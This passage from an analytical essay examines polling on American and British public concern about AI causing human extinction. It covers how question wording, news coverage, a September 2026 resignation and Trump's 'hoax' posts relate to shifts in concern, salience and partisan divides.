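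If the figures are comparable, concern fell by ten points in 20 months while AI became much more capable. Public concern evidently doesn't depend only on AI's capabilities. The first survey took place during heavy coverage of the pause letter, so the decline fits the idea that concern fades as coverage does.

Using AI doesn't seem to reduce concern about it, which weakens another possible explanation, that people relaxed as they grew used to chatbots. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Frequent users probably also read more about AI, so using it may not be what causes their concern.

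Answers to questions like these can overstate people's concern, because some respondents will call almost any catastrophe on a pollster's list likely. In the same 2023 survey, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and a quarter thought the same of an alien invasion.

YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who chose AI as a top threat to human survival jumped by ten percentage points in 2023, after six years of polling on the question. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out that year, but it was also ChatGPT's first full year, so the rise can't be credited to the warnings alone.

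The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, a summary of Pew's figures by America's New Majority Project, reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the next survey. In 2025 it was 50%. The question covers all worries about AI, including privacy and jobs, which may be why the share stayed high while concern about extinction fell.

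### Two answers from the same people

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, shows how wording changes a result. In the poll, 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose the humans and only 33% chose the agents.

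The same people answered both questions in the same survey, so neither the date nor the sample can explain the gap. In the first question, people could say they were concerned about survival without comparing it to anything, while in the second they had to choose between concerns. Someone who was very concerned about AI escaping control but slightly more concerned about terrorists using it would be in the 73% but not the 33%.

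Both figures are accurate, but people can quote the 73% to show that the public fears rogue AI or the 33% to show that it has other worries. The 73% also can't be added to the YouGov series, because Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival and YouGov asks about the end of the human race. Combining them would make concern seem to have doubled since late 2024.

AI Impacts lists another mismatch between polls from early 2023. In January, before GPT-4 and the pause letter, 55% of respondents to a Monmouth University poll said they were worried about an existential threat from AI. In April, after both, YouGov's figure was 46%. The two polls used different questions and methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that the letter made people less worried.

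### The week after Coxon resigned

September 2026 looks like a natural experiment, a sudden change outside researchers' control that lets them compare before with after. Coxon chose the date of his resignation, but nothing suggests he chose it because public opinion was already changing. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, which suggests that the salience of AI increased more in one week than in the whole previous year.

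That rate of change is striking, but it doesn't show how important AI had become to voters. If 1% had named AI as their main issue before the resignation and 3% afterwards, salience would have tripled, but 97% would still have named something else. The available polls suggest a similar pattern. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the AI industry spent millions to defeat, commissioned the poll. His group would surely have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable.

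In October, AI was still near the bottom of the list of issues voters considered most important. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when the New York Times and Siena asked voters for the most important issue in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. The economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem.

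Even when respondents could name only one issue, AI ranked above crime and gun policy in the New York Times poll of battleground states, and above education in the Reuters poll. Hashim and colleagues point out that guns and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues either, yet the minority who care intensely can swing an election. Campaigns also treated AI as important. Technology and AI were the sixth-largest subject of Democrats' advertising, and one advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But much of the Democrats' AI message was about data centres and tax breaks for the companies that build them, so voters who name AI as their main issue may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than extinction.

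Other parts of public opinion changed much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as at the end of March. That share could have risen and fallen back in the six months between the polls, but the results don't suggest that the September warnings greatly changed people's general opinion of AI.

Support for regulation was already common. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. The questions are too different to calculate a trend, but most Americans clearly supported rules for AI without Coxon having to persuade them.

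Polls found more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

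People can strongly support a policy but give it little weight when they vote. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. A candidate who opposes guardrails disagrees with most voters, but may lose very few votes if hardly anyone votes on the issue. Agenda-setting therefore matters to campaigners, because making an issue more salient can lead people to vote on opinions they already hold.

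### Coverage and events

September is harder to interpret than a true experiment because Amodei's essay, the legislators' demands and Trump's "hoax" post all followed within a week of the resignation. Journalists had to cover each of these events, and each also spread the warning or the reply to it.

Suppose a reader became worried after seeing an article about Amodei's essay. She may have reacted to the number of stories about extinction that week, or to Amodei's report that AI had started to advance much faster. If he was right, the second reaction was sensible, because she had learned something true. A pollster would record the same answer for either reaction.

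According to Blue Rose, the salience of AI rose more in one week of resignations, essays and arguments in September than in a full year that included the Hugging Face attack in July. If the firm's figures are right, this suggests that publicity mattered more than the attack itself. However, many people may have first heard about the attack in September, when Amodei and others cited it, so it could still have contributed to the September rise.

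Domestic events can't fully explain the rise in worry in America, because worry seems to have risen elsewhere too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings. Britons had read many of the same stories about Coxon, though they had no midterm elections to think about.

To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events, researchers would need to compare people who lived through the same week but saw different amounts of AI news for unrelated reasons. If a hurricane filled the local news in one state while viewers in a similar state heard about Coxon every evening, any later difference in their opinions about AI would mostly reflect the coverage. Social media makes such comparisons difficult because a post with more than 100 million views reaches people in both states.

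### Liberals and conservatives move apart

For years, concern about AI hardly differed by party. In October 2025, the research website Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of people's politics on their overall concern. Its model, which also included other personal characteristics, explained only 8% of the variation in concern between people.

By September 2026, liberals and conservatives were clearly divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which uses a survey conducted on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats thought AI's risks were very serious, compared with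 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

The two YouGov figures are three years apart, so they don't establish whether Trump's posts of 12–14 September widened the gap between liberals and conservatives. Conservatives were as concerned as in 2023, while liberals had become more concerned. Trump may have stopped conservatives from becoming more worried along with everybody else. Or liberals may have reacted against him, since he had been promoting the AI industry long before he used the word "hoax". It would take weekly results to show whether the gap widened before or after he posted.

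Polls also differed on which party gained from the issue. On 15 September, the day after Trump's "hoax" post, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage and that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted regulation. Most of the Times/Siena interviews presumably took place before the post, so voters may have changed their minds after it. But the pollsters also used different samples and questions, and either could explain the different results.

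Many Republicans had not adopted Trump's position, at least at first. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September about whether safety or innovation mattered more to them in AI. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%, and Democrats by 80% to 10%. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. A partisan cue would have the most potential to influence this large undecided group, because they like the president and have not yet formed an opinion about his policy.

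By October most voters thought both the Trump administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). On the day of the "hoax" post, Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) had reported that CNN's polling analyst Harry Enten described the president as badly out of step with voters on AI.

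### Whether the accusation changes minds

There is little direct evidence of how people react when they hear a warning called "hype" or a "hoax". The polls taken after Trump's posts can't isolate that effect, because people who heard his accusation had usually heard the warning too, and no pollster controlled who heard which.

The closest experimental evidence concerns climate change. In a 2015 study, the psychologist Sander van der Linden showed some Americans a two-minute video claiming that global warming was a swindle. They were less likely than a control group to believe that scientists broadly agree about human-caused warming, and less likely to sign a petition about it. A hoax accusation may be more effective against warnings about AI, because researchers disagree about extinction far more than climate scientists disagree about warming. But it may also be less effective, because Americans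 in 2026 could use the technology themselves and read about its accidents.

An accusation could also reduce people's trust in the speaker without reducing their belief in the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans both distrusted the executives and were concerned about the danger many of those executives describe. Someone who told these people that Altman or Amodei can't be trusted would be repeating what they already believed.

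Distrust of AI companies may increase public support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems if they saw AI as riskier or trusted the government, and less likely if they trusted AI companies. These are correlations from a single year, so they can't show that a loss of trust causes support for regulation.

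If the relationship is causal, though, the marketing charge would affect policy in two opposite ways. A voter who hears that an AI company is exaggerating the danger to sell its products may fear AI less, which would make her less likely to support restrictions. She may also trust the company less, which would make her more likely to support them. The charge would help Sacks, who wants few rules, only if the first effect were larger. The second could help Bender and Hanna, who want tighter rules for AI companies.

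An experiment could measure both effects by giving every participant the same warning, then randomly assigning them to read nothing more, a claim that the danger is a hoax, or a claim that the company is warning people for profit. Researchers would then ask participants separately about the danger, the speaker and regulation. They would also need to vary who makes the accusation, since a Republican who reads the word "hoax" under Trump's name gets a partisan cue as well as an argument.
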